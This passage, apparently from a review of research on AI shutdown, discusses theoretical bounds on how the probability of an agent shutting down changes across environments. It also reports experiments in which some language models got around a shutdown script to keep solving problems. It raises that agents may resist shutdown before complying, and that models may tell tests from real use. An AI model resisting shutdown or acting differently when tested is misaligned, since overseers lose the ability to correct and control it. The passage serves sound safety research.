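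The other setting concerns one fixed policy, such as a language model, whose reward function may be unknown. Its states include embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. The policy's action probabilities can change at a rate of at most b as an embedding moves. The distance between two environments is the total change in their transition probabilities, plus b/2 times the number of states times the total movement of the embeddings.

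In this setting, safety is the probability that the agent eventually shuts down. A small change in the environment can reduce this probability by much more than the size of the change. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, and a new environment adds a 0.01% chance per step of escaping for good. The agent is exposed to this risk for about a hundred steps, so its probability of eventually shutting down falls from 100% to about 99%, a drop a hundred times larger than the change per step.

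For small enough changes, Gunter and colleagues prove that the drop per unit of distance is less than

(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of shutdown states,

where λ measures how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it can still reach shutdown. In the example, λ is 0.99, so with one shutdown state the multiplier is 10,100. The transition probabilities change by 0.0002 in total, which would allow a drop of 202 percentage points. The bound is therefore uninformative here, although the true drop is only one point.

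The bound also becomes stricter as the number of states grows. Suppose λ is 0.9, b is 1, there are 1,000 states and one shutdown state, and only the embeddings move. The bound then guarantees a drop of less than one percentage point only if each embedding moves by less than about two ten-billionths. A language model has far more than 1,000 states.

The probability of shutdown can rise abruptly, but it can't fall abruptly. If an agent never shuts down, adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at each step makes it certain to shut down eventually, but only after a million steps on average. Gunter and colleagues note that such a delayed shutdown would hardly make an AI system safe, and that an agent that eventually shuts down may have resisted first.

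### What has been measured

Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept solving problems 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over any other reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt explained how to shut down.

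These results show that trained systems sometimes avoid shutdown, but don't test the counting theorems. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, a prompt is a parameter that redirects the model's decision. The researchers chose the few prompts they tried, so their results don't show how models would behave under most prompts or most goals.

In another 2026 experiment, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins without preferring longer episodes to shorter ones, although the agents could press a button to delay the end. The agents came close to the maximum on both aims. At least in small worlds, developers can therefore train for an attitude to shutdown that few randomly drawn goals would produce. Thorstad points out that such an agent may give up any number of coins by ending the episode early half the time.

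None of these works estimates w, which would require training many agents and comparing the goals they learn. Near-optimality can be measured in a grid world, where a computer can find the best policy, but not in most real tasks. The bisimulation distance is also slow to compute. For two environments with 1,000 states each, the general algorithm's running time includes a factor of 2 × 10¹⁵.

The quantities in the fixed-policy setting are easier to estimate, because developers can calculate how quickly a network's outputs change and how far apart its embeddings of test and deployment inputs are. Gunter and colleagues call for experiments on whether shutdown behaviour remains stable under larger changes than their bounds allow. They also expect the embeddings to move further apart as models get better at telling tests from real use, which would weaken the guarantee for the most capable models.
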